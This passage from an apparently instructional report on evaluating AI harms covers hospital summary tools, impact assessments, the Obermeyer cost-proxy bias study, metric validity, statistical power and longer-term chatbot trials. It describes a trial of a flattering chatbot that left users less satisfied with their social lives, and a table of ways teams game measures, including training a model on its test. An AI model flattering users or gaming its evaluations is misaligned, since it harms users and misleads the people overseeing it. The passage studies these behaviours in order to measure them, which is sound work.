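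| The summary makes a serious condition sound milder, and the doctor refers the patient late | Patients whose scans say "severe" wait longer for a referral | Weeks to months | Severe; nobody can give back the lost time |
| A doctor copies a mistake into the record, and later summaries repeat it | More statements in a sample of records have no original test or examination behind them | Months to years | Varies; reversible only if someone finds it |
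| The summary leaves out women's symptoms more often than men's, and their conditions go untreated | Reviewers find more omissions for women, and women return more often with the same complaint | Weeks to months | Moderate; mostly reversible |
| Doctors save time, but pharmacists and nurses spend more time correcting orders | Calls to doctors about unclear orders increase, and other patients' medicines arrive later | Weeks | Mild for each person; reversible |

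The fourth row comes from one doctor's comment in the study by Kahl and colleagues. A summary had left out a patient's severe premenstrual disorder, even though the medication for it had recently changed, and the doctor wondered whether the model was biased. One case can't establish bias, but it is a good enough reason to count similar omissions.

Any of the five may be wrong. In a pilot for *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, doctors who often relied on summaries linked to the source notes finished their reviews faster and no less accurately. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covered 100 visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average doesn't rule out a fatal error, but these results should make the hospital less sure of its first row.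 The pilot is also a reason to ask the vendor for links to the notes.

### Templates, and what 107 of them produced

Many organisations get their hypotheses by filling in an impact assessment template. Some laws require such an assessment, and some funders require a similar review. Filling in a template takes a few people some hours, and it ensures that somebody at least asks who will be affected and how.

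Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, studied 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming platform and interviewed eight of its staff. Product teams answered more than two dozen questions about systems for recommendations, personalisation and subscriptions, with help from a trained representative. Three of the questions covered realistic worst cases, downstream effects, and the point at which the team would correct unequal results.

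The teams came up with specific harms. One system automatically compiled an artist's songs only if the artist had a minimum number of tracks, which excluded artists with small catalogues. Fraud checks could block genuine subscribers. The assessments also led to formal projects on recommendations and search, and to systems that used less personal data.

But many teams could not say how large a difference between groups should worry them, and they had trouble measuring long-term effects. They often lacked the time and engineers to run the tests they had identified. Because each system depended on others, teams couldn't always trace an output to the listener. The process also did not involve people who might have been harmed, which Ashar and colleagues list as a limitation. The study does not show how often the teams' expectations were right.

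*Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) argues that a deeper fault of templates is that they treat whoever fills them in as a neutral observer. People's ideas of harm come partly from their own lives, their employers and the news. While teaching ethics at an AI organisation, De Miguel Velazquez noticed that some practitioners worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others worried about bias and overreliance. The paper is a three-page proposal for a survey and interviews, so it has no findings yet. If the argument is right, two teams could fill in the same form for the same product and list different harms. A company could easily check this by giving two teams the same form and comparing their answers.

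Forms also encourage copying. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Some copying makes sense when one model is a modified version of another, but a copied section can't describe what the new version will be used for.

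### Failure analysis from safety engineering

Failure mode and effects analysis, long used in the aerospace and car industries, starts from the process instead of a form. A team diagrams every step, asks how each could go wrong, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a priority number. A related method, system theoretic process analysis, maps how the parts of a system interact and looks for harm that those interactions could cause. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) found that practitioners liked the structure of both methods but worried about using them before anyone knew where and how a system would operate. The hospital has this information, but the developer of a general-purpose model mostly doesn't.

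The main difficulty is getting busy people into one room. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes an English hospital trust that invited 70 staff and got 14. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that a children's department assessed eight processes, and calls this a good result given the time required and the usual staff shortages.

The priority number is also misleading. Shebl and colleagues give the example of two failures that both score 192. One has a severity of 3 and a probability of 8, the other has the reverse, and both have a detection score of 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second to only 216. The scores are ranks, and a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4, so their product has no clear meaning. Multiplying estimated chances along a path, as the hospital did, is valid,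 although the result is only as good as the estimates.

Looking for failures can also make a team overlook harms that occur when every step works as designed, as at the benefits office.

### Prompts inside developers' tools

A third approach is to raise the question while developers are building the product. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool of this kind for people writing prompts for a language model. An alert symbol opened a sidebar with news of similar incidents and uses that a language model had suggested. Developers could then open and edit a tree diagram of uses, the people each use might affect and how it might harm them. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, did not include the tree.

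Wang and colleagues tested Farsight and Farsight Lite on 42 people at one large technology company. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser, without help. Participants then worked on a toxic-comment classifier using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a document combining two existing guides, with 14 people in each group. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

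On average, Farsight users named 2.4 more harms in the last exercise than in the first, Farsight Lite users named 3.0 more, and people who had used the document named 0.1 fewer. After using Farsight, more participants also thought about people who would never use the product, and about harms that follow from other harms.

Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged how likely and how severe each harm was, and their ratings showed no significant improvement in either. But the raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant had suggested that a wrong summary might damage journalists' reputations, and three raters scored the severity of that harm as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. The study therefore shows that Farsight produced longer lists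 of harms, but not whether the lists were better. It also didn't test whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

Such tools take each developer only minutes, but they tend to miss whatever the language model doesn't suggest. Some of Farsight's news stories also had little to do with the product. *RiskLens* (2026) tries to improve the match by ranking past incidents according to a product's technical, operational and user-facing attributes. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) warns that language models may produce duplicate hazards, generic failures and lists with missing causal links, and recommends tying every item to evidence about the actual device. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who volunteer to test these tools are more likely to care about the subject already, which leaves doubt about who benefits.

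### Asking the people affected

Patients know things about their records that developers don't, such as which error they have to correct at every appointment. They may also be less hopeful about AI than developers are. In the survey for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. These views concern AI in general, not hospital software, but the gap is a reason for developers not to assume that others share their outlook.

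A survey is the cheapest way to ask people what harms they expect. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes one in which people read a scenario and wrote down something that could go wrong, how likely it was, and what might follow. Together, those answers are close to a harm hypothesis. *ECHO* (2025) uses a language model to list the people involved in a field, then pairs each of them with each type of AI bias to make short scenarios. Survey participants choose the harms they would expect in each scenario from a fixed list, which makes answers easy to compare but is a poor way to discover a harm that nobody has thought of.

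Interviews and workshops cost more but can produce more detail. The hospital might pay ten patients with long medical histories, two relatives and three pharmacists for an afternoon. It could show each patient a trial summary next to the original notes and ask what would happen if a doctor believed it. Without payment, the only people who come will be those who can afford an unpaid afternoon, and Bogen recommends compensation that supports meaningful participation. Participants also need something short to react to. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a brief summary of a system's risks and benefits, tested with the help of 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public.

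Consultation tends to miss people who are too ill or too busy to come, and people who don't know that the system affects them. Even those who take part may not notice a slow change in their care, so the hospital would still need to check its records.

### How the exercise goes wrong

Some lists of harms are too long for anyone to act on. One Farsight user felt scared and overwhelmed by the number of possible harms, and others complained that the tool didn't tell them what to do about the harms. A grading scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) could encourage such lists. Its top grade goes to teams that have evaluated all of a system's potential impacts, and the grade below to those that have evaluated the most consequential and likely ones. The lower grade describes the more useful assessment, because no team can evaluate every potential impact. A team would do better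 to choose about five hypotheses, starting with severe harms that can't be reversed, give each one a named person and a date for checking it, and keep the rest on file.

Other lists contain only what the team could imagine. Rao and colleagues compared the risks on model cards with harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, made up 22% of the recorded harms but 4% of the risks that developers mentioned. A hospital team might never think of a controlling husband who reads his wife's summary on a shared computer. Reading past incidents and complaints helps fill such gaps. It helps less with slow harms because the databases used by Li and colleagues, as they explain, define an incident as a single event.

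Consultation can also come too late. Suppose the hospital invites patients a week before launch, and they ask to see and correct their summaries. The contract doesn't provide for this, so the hospital rewrites a leaflet instead. If it had asked before choosing a vendor, it could have made patient access a requirement. Before inviting anyone, the team should be able to name an open decision that the answers could change. Ahmad and colleagues collected their ratings early enough to alter the product before its market launch, although the raters they list were clinical staff, not patients.

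### Is this just guesswork?

A sceptic could say that the hospital's table is guesswork. Shebl and colleagues tested a similar objection. Two hospital teams had used failure analysis to examine how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. The researchers compared the results with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years.

The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the 22 incidents. Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. The teams also scored most failures as likely to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Staff don't report everything, which may explain part of that gap, and 22 incidents is a small sample. The 13 matches are also an imperfect measure of skill, because a longer list would have matched more incidents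 even if the teams were no more skilled.

Evidence about AI is less direct. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to US investors. In 45% of cases the company had already disclosed that type of risk, though almost half of the valid matches were based on a general sentence about the company's AI. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security attacks, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or elections. Companies have to disclose only what would matter to an investor, so they may well have foreseen some of the harms they left out.

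The objection is largely right about numerical estimates. The hospital teams misjudged how often failures would happen, and Farsight's raters couldn't agree on how bad a harm would be, so a score of 192 against 180 is not a good reason to choose one hypothesis over another. The objection is weaker when applied to naming kinds of harm. Bias and technical failure, the risks that developers mention most, account for about half of the harms in the incident database that Rao and colleagues used.

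A harm hypothesis also only has to tell someone where to look. If the hospital is wrong about clashing prescriptions, it loses the time its pharmacists spend counting them, but if it never lists late referrals, nobody compares the waiting times and the harm can go on for years. Records can also fill some of the gaps. All 22 antibiotic incidents were in the trust's database before the teams met, so searching it first would have found the omitted doses.

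## Choosing measures that track the harm itself

A harm hypothesis includes a sign to look for, but somebody still has to decide exactly what to count. The hospital expects that some patients will get a drug that clashes with one the summary left out. Its evaluators have to decide whether a clash counts if a pharmacist catches it before the patient takes the drug, or if the doctor knew about it and judged the alternative to be worse. Two careful people could decide differently and get very different rates from the same records.

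*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) borrows a procedure for this from the social sciences. The team defines the concept, builds an instrument to measure it, uses the instrument, and then checks whether the results fit the definition. The hospital might define a clash as a prescription that a pharmacist would have refused to dispense if the omitted medicine had been on the record. To measure clashes, it could have two pharmacists read 200 randomly chosen prescriptions from each ward every month. In the last step, the team would check whether pharmacists find more clashes on wards with the tool only because they look harder there. Harvey and colleagues say that designers often skip the definition, which leaves no way to tell how well the instrument works.

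A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to measure, in the people it is meant to cover, and still does so once people are rewarded based on it. Suppose the hospital counted the automatic warnings from its prescribing software instead of relying on the pharmacists. The software also warns about harmless combinations, so the count would include more than the harm. It checks only medicines on file, so it would miss harmful combinations in patients who get some of their medicines elsewhere. And if managers started to judge wards by the count, doctors could lower it by ordering drugs over the phone. The count would still be reliable, meaning that anyone who repeated it would get the same number.

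### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses more help, such as a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so algorithms help to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

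In a hypothetical example, two women each have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. One is white and sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other is Black, works shifts and lives far from the clinic, so she misses appointments and her care costs $7,199. The programme provides a nurse to anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. The algorithm predicts both costs perfectly, and only the first woman gets a nurse. If the second woman then develops a fifth illness that adds $1,000 to her costs, she gets a nurse too, but by then she is sicker than the first woman was. Improving the algorithm's accuracy would not change this, because its cost predictions are already correct.

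The women are invented, but the $1,801 difference in their costs is the study's estimate of how much less Black patients' care cost per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from factors such as transport, demands from jobs and children, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

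The usual checks would not have found this. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. A comparison of total spending would also have looked reassuring, since Black patients cost more on average ($8,442, against $7,540 for white patients). But Black patients were also sicker, and the shortfall in spending on them appears only when comparing patients who are equally ill.

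To estimate the effect on places, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no hospital knows in advance, so the researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

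| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but made the model somewhat worse at finding high-cost patients. Whether that lower accuracy matters depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was in part a reasonable target, since the programme was also meant to save money. But they point out that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, which total cost measures poorly.

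The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count could still understate their needs. The researchers therefore also checked blood pressure and blood tests, which again showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Like the programme, the researchers assumed that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help, and they did not test this.

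### What has happened to such tools since

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers changed the target to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include the improvement in a later version.

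A 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Optum, the company behind the algorithm, as calling the conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were also supposed to use other information, above all the doctor's expertise. But Obermeyer and colleagues had data showing that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

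Other companies checked their own products. Milliman (2020) applied the study's definition of bias to two of its models, which use diagnoses to make predictions, and reported no sign of bias. But a year later, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), which drew on work with dozens of organisations, concluded that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health system.

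Cost is still a common prediction target. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), a trade magazine, describes a study of more than 61,000 people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. An AI model identified 41% of the most expensive patients, compared with 29% for an older method, and the magazine treats this as better identification of people who need care. An article in HIT Consultant (2026) recommends projected cost as a "practical proxy for clinical severity". *Care Coordination Engagement Patterns in Long-Term Patients* (Oreskovic, Allon and Erwin, 2025) describes a Massachusetts General Hospital algorithm that combines cost with other criteria. It selects people who have several chronic conditions, use a lot of care and are likely to become expensive. We can't tell from these examples what share of tools still predict cost, but they show that the practice continued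 for years after the earlier study.

US law now bars hospitals and insurers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through such tools, and the US Department of Health and Human Services confirmed in June 2026 that it still enforces the ban for race. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* also requires them to look for tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability. The algorithm in the study used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to list it, but nothing in its inputs would have pointed to race, because the fault was in the target it predicted.

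The better check is to compare people with the same score and see whether they are equally badly off. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends doing this before release, using insurance claims linked to clinical records, and asking what the target measures and for whom. The check need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a statistical method that identified the least biased of the three targets in the table using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. The benefits office could run the same kind of check using claimants' rent arrears.

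### Why ready-made measures go unused

Reusing a measure that someone else has already built and tested can save evaluators time, and researchers have published many datasets, benchmarks and tools for measuring representational harms. These harms occur when a system demeans a social group, shows it in a worse light than others, or ignores its existence. Harvey and colleagues asked 12 people who evaluate language-model products how well these instruments work. The interviewees knew of a range of instruments, but no more than two of the 12 used any one of them, and five had found none they could use.

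Validity was one of the main reasons. One interviewee opened a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Others kept finding mislabelled examples. Half the group were uncomfortable using any public benchmark, because a model's developer may have trained it on the answers.

Every interviewee had also rejected instruments for being too general. For example, a list of stereotypes from casual chat is little help in testing a workplace assistant. Some couldn't interpret the results. One said that after running a test you have a number and must still ask, "when will this number become problematic?" Security rules and data licences prevented the use of other instruments. Some people built their own because they had no time to search for existing ones.

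Some interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms that they didn't know how to fix. This makes sense for planning a week's work, but it's a bad rule for deciding whether to release a product. If nobody can fix a serious harm, the team has more reason to find out how common it is, since the remaining options are to limit the product or not release it.

Harvey and colleagues warn that their sample probably leans towards people who had trouble with these instruments. They cold-emailed 73 practitioners, which led to one interview, and found the other participants by other means. We can therefore use the study to learn why people reject instruments, but not to estimate how often they do.

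*Measuring What Matters*, the 2025 review, covers 791 measures from 257 papers and describes each one as part of a chain. At the hospital, the number of omitted medicines per 1,000 summaries would be an attribute, an observable property of the system. A limit on that number would be a criterion, and exceeding it would be a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. The harm would be what the patient goes through after taking the wrong drug.

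Most of the measures stop well short of assessing harm to users. For example, one counts how often a model completes a sentence offensively but doesn't measure how those completions affect readers. *Measuring What Matters* found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to a harm that users later experienced. It found an explicit criterion for only 26.9% of the measures, and these criteria were often vague, such as that good explanations should be "stable". About 90% of the measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and none concerns violence that technology makes easier.

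A paper that introduces a measure is unlikely to include a follow-up study of harm, so some of the missing evidence linking measures to harm may exist elsewhere. The main search also ended with papers from August 2023, before most work on current language models. Still, an evaluator who borrows a measure should assume only that it detects a hazard, and check the link to harm locally. To test whether it is counting the right omissions, the hospital could compare wards to see whether those with more omissions also have more clashing prescriptions.

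### Combined scores and guardrails

A team with several measures can combine them into one score or keep some separate as guardrail metrics. Suppose the vendor offers the hospital a new version of the summary tool. The hospital gives each version 10 points for every minute it saves a doctor per summary, adds the percentage of doctors who like the summaries, and subtracts 2 points for every medicine omitted per 1,000 summaries. It also sets a guardrail of 22 omissions per 1,000 summaries, slightly above the current 20 to allow for chance variation.

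| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per summary | 4 | 6 |
| Doctors who like the summaries | 70% | 78% |
| Medicines omitted per 1,000 summaries | 20 | 30 |
| Combined score | 70 | 78 |
| Guardrail of 22 omissions | Pass | Fail |

The new version passes on the combined score but fails the guardrail. By the hospital's earlier estimates, the extra omissions would raise clashing prescriptions from about 36 to about 55 a year.

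The score also includes a trade-off that nobody discussed. An extra omission lowers the score by 2 points, and saving 12 seconds per summary offsets that loss. Over 1,000 summaries, the hospital is accepting one more omitted medicine in exchange for 200 minutes of doctors' time. That might be reasonable, since doctors could spend the time with other patients. But someone should have to defend the trade-off openly, and a combined score lets everyone avoid doing so.

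Combined scores are useful for systems that rank people, because ranking requires a single number. The improved target for the health-care algorithm also combined health and cost. Guardrails, meanwhile, produce false alarms. If each of ten independent guardrails stops 5% of harmless releases by chance, together they will stop about 40%. It is better to have two or three guardrails, for harms the team would not trade for any likely benefit, and to leave other harms in the score.

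Guardrails can also protect people who have no say in choosing the main metric. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022), a study with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, describes one team that was building fraud detection for money-transfer companies. The fraud specialists wanted a strict model, the business side wanted a lenient one, and the argument nearly became "a literal fight". The team finally gave in to the commercial side, and its manager said that the customer, in this case the transfer company, defines the best metric. People whose payments the model might wrongly block took no part in the discussion. They probably gained from the lenient model, but only because the company's interests happened to match theirs. A limit on wrongly blocked payments would have protected them whichever side won.

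### Averages, severity and expert judgement

An average can improve while one group does worse. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 summaries are about patients who needed an interpreter. A new version cuts omissions from 200 to 180 overall, but among those 500 summaries they rise from 15 to 30. Results by group would reveal this, provided the hospital records who needed an interpreter. Several of the teams that Madaio and colleagues studied couldn't get such data because of their companies' privacy rules. Some considered collecting it from their own colleagues, though one participant objected that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". Breaking results down by group also doesn't fix an invalid measure. The health-care algorithm passed when the researchers compared its cost predictions by race, and failed only when they compared how ill the patients were.

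Counting errors gives the same weight to a forgotten vitamin pill and a forgotten blood thinner. A product manager for a text-prediction system told Madaio and colleagues that the usual measure, how often people accept a suggestion, was "not a success metric", and that the team had invented new measures of output quality and how catastrophic failures are. The simplest way to include severity is to report a separate count for each grade of severity. Multiplying frequency by severity instead causes the problems that Shebl and colleagues found with priority numbers. Graders need written examples of each grade, or they may agree as little as Farsight's raters did.

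An expert can tell when an omission was sensible, which a count doesn't show. But experts are slow, and they tend to accept the system's starting point, as the doctors in the care programme mostly did. The hospital could have experts decide what to count and read a random sample of cases every month, and use the counts to follow changes over time. Users' opinions are less useful for this, especially when a developer also trains the model to win their approval.

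### How teams game a measure

The third part of validity, that a measure still works once people are rewarded for it, is hard to test in advance. For example, suppose the hospital's guardrail allows each new version two more omissions per 1,000 than the version before. After five releases the number could rise from 20 to 30 without any release failing, although a guardrail fixed at 22 would have stopped a version with 30. This can happen without anyone intending it, if each team uses the increase it is allowed. Comparing every version with the original prevents this drift.

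The other signs in the table are inferences from how each measure works, and most have innocent explanations too.

| Choice | How a team can game it | How that shows |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | Improves whatever is cheapest and lets a harm measure slip | The score rises while one of its parts gets worse, or the weights change just before a release |
| Guardrail metric | Uses up the allowance at every release, or tests too few cases to detect a change | Results are always just inside the limit, or the report gives no margin of error |
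| Average | Adds easy cases to the test | The mix of cases changes between versions |
| Results by group | Defines groups so broadly that differences cancel out | The groups differ from those in the harm hypothesis, or "other" is large |
| Frequency | Fixes many trivial errors | The total falls but the number of severe errors doesn't |
| Severity | Regrades severe errors as moderate | Severe errors fall and moderate ones rise by about the same number |
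| Fixed test questions | Trains the model on the test, or adjusts it until those questions pass | Scores drop on newly written questions |
| Expert judgement | Picks sympathetic experts or shows them selected cases | The product team chose both, and the report records no disagreement |

Most of these checks need the separate results behind a headline figure, so an outside reviewer should ask for those first. It also helps to have someone outside the product team write down the definitions, weights and limits before the test, and to keep some test cases hidden from that team. Graders who rate the severity of an error shouldn't know which version produced it.

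### The case against numbers

Some people object to turning certain harms into numbers at all. Suppose a summary describes a patient as "drug-seeking" because of an old note, and doctors treat her coldly for years. A dignity score of 2.3 out of 5 would capture very little of what happened to her, and it would let a manager weigh her humiliation against minutes saved. Researchers have tried to measure such harms, for instance by asking people whether an AI system treated them as less than fully human. But *Measuring What Matters* reports that about 17% of the measures it reviewed were based on people's perceptions, and that it was difficult to tell which harms these indicated.

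This is a strong argument against putting dignity into a combined score, which requires giving it a numerical weight, but a weaker one against counting. The hospital can count how many records contain the phrase "drug-seeking" without deciding how much each one matters, and it would learn whether this happened to one patient or to four hundred. Leaving the harm out of the figures doesn't protect dignity from being sacrificed for other goals either, because a harm that never appears in a release report is as easy to neglect as the unmeasured task in the two-task model.

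A count is the wrong test when one case is enough to justify stopping. If a summary tells a violent husband where his wife is staying, the hospital should stop using that feature without waiting to measure how often this happens. A team can list in advance the events that require a halt after a single confirmed case, and give the patient's own account, with her permission, to whoever makes the decision.

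## Measuring harms that are rare or slow to appear

If one confirmed case isn't enough to halt a release, the team has to show that the new version does more harm than the old one. For a rare harm, that takes a very large number of users. Suppose that each month 5 in every 10,000 users of a chatbot stop taking a prescribed medicine because of something it told them, and that a new version would raise this to 10. If the developer gives each version to 10,000 users for a month and compares the counts, the test has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the increase. Among 800 million users, the new version would harm 400,000 more people a month.

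### How many users a test needs

On average, the test would find 5 cases in one group and 10 in the other, but counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. The standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is roughly the square root of their sum, here √15, or about 3.9 cases. By convention, researchers treat a difference as real only if it is larger than 1.96 standard deviations, or 7.6 cases in this test, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. The expected difference is 5, so the developer notices the harm only if chance adds at least 2.6 more. The probability of that, called the test's power, is about 25%.

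Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The number of users they need in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.0005 and 0.001, and 0.84 is the extra margin, in standard deviations, that raises the power from 50% to 80%. The formula gives about 47,000 per group. Groups of that size would have about 24 and 47 cases, and a difference of 17 would be statistically significant.

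| Cases per 10,000 users, old and new version | Users needed in each group | Extra people harmed among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 100 | 4,700 | 4 million |
| 5 and 10 | 47,000 | 400,000 |
| 5 and 6 | 862,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 470,000 | 40,000 |

If a test finds no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of users tested, at 95% confidence. For 10,000 users, that is 3 in 10,000, or 240,000 people among 800 million.

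A large company can easily run the bigger test, since two groups of 47,000 are about 0.01% of 800 million users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It says platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year.

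Recording the harm is the harder part. The developer needs 94,000 users in each group if its records include only half the cases. If they include every case but also wrongly flag 20 users per 10,000 in both groups, it needs about 172,000 in each. If nobody records whether users stop taking their medicine, the developer can't detect that harm with any number of users. Some recording is clearly possible, since OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of distress.

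### Trials that last for weeks

Adding users doesn't help if the harm takes two months to appear and the test ends after two weeks. Sigerson and colleagues say platform experiments usually last between three days and three months. Researchers have started to run longer randomised trials to study slower effects of chatbots.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (anything, a set personal question or a set impersonal one). Questionnaires covered loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional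 dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

The differences between the conditions were small. Among people who spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

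The trial can't show that heavy use caused this, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for what happened later. Someone whose marriage broke up in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Few participants were heavy users, since average use was just over five minutes a day and the highest was under 28 minutes.

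Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people who typed for 4.4. Matching them on time therefore compares ordinary voice users with people who typed more than usual. Comparing everyone assigned to each condition, without adjusting for time, would avoid this. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use. They could ask half the participants to stop, much as Meta did in a study of people who deactivated their accounts.

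The trial had no group without a chatbot either. Loneliness fell slightly overall, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain it. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app at several institutions, loneliness fell over the semester among participants with and without the app, though somewhat faster with it. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole improvement.

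#### When a short test flatters the product

Some effects change direction or size as people get used to a system. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of the model Llama-3.1-70B to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and asked them to talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

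In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, people felt sadder each week about ending their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. A month of warm conversation brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. A one-day test would have measured the warm versions when they were most appealing, before most of the attachment had formed.

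Kirk and colleagues also calculated a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one additional person to be affected. For every 23 people given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want it more while liking it less. This describes a trend in someone's ratings, not a diagnosis of addiction, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. But the figure is easier to use in a release decision than an average difference in points, because a team can divide the number of users by it to estimate how many additional people would be affected.

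*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people that compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. Those with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But they rated satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, even though they spent just as much time with other people.

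The difference is small, and the researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory. They also chose dilemmas in which agreeing with the user could do harm, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary conversations. The trial is useful because the researchers asked about life outside the chat. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day trial of personalised models with 992 people, notes that researchers have largely left such effects unexamined.

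#### When a short test exaggerates the harm

A short test can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. Many experiments have found that a chatbot can change people's political views in one conversation, but the researchers pay people to have it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then for an eight-week trial.

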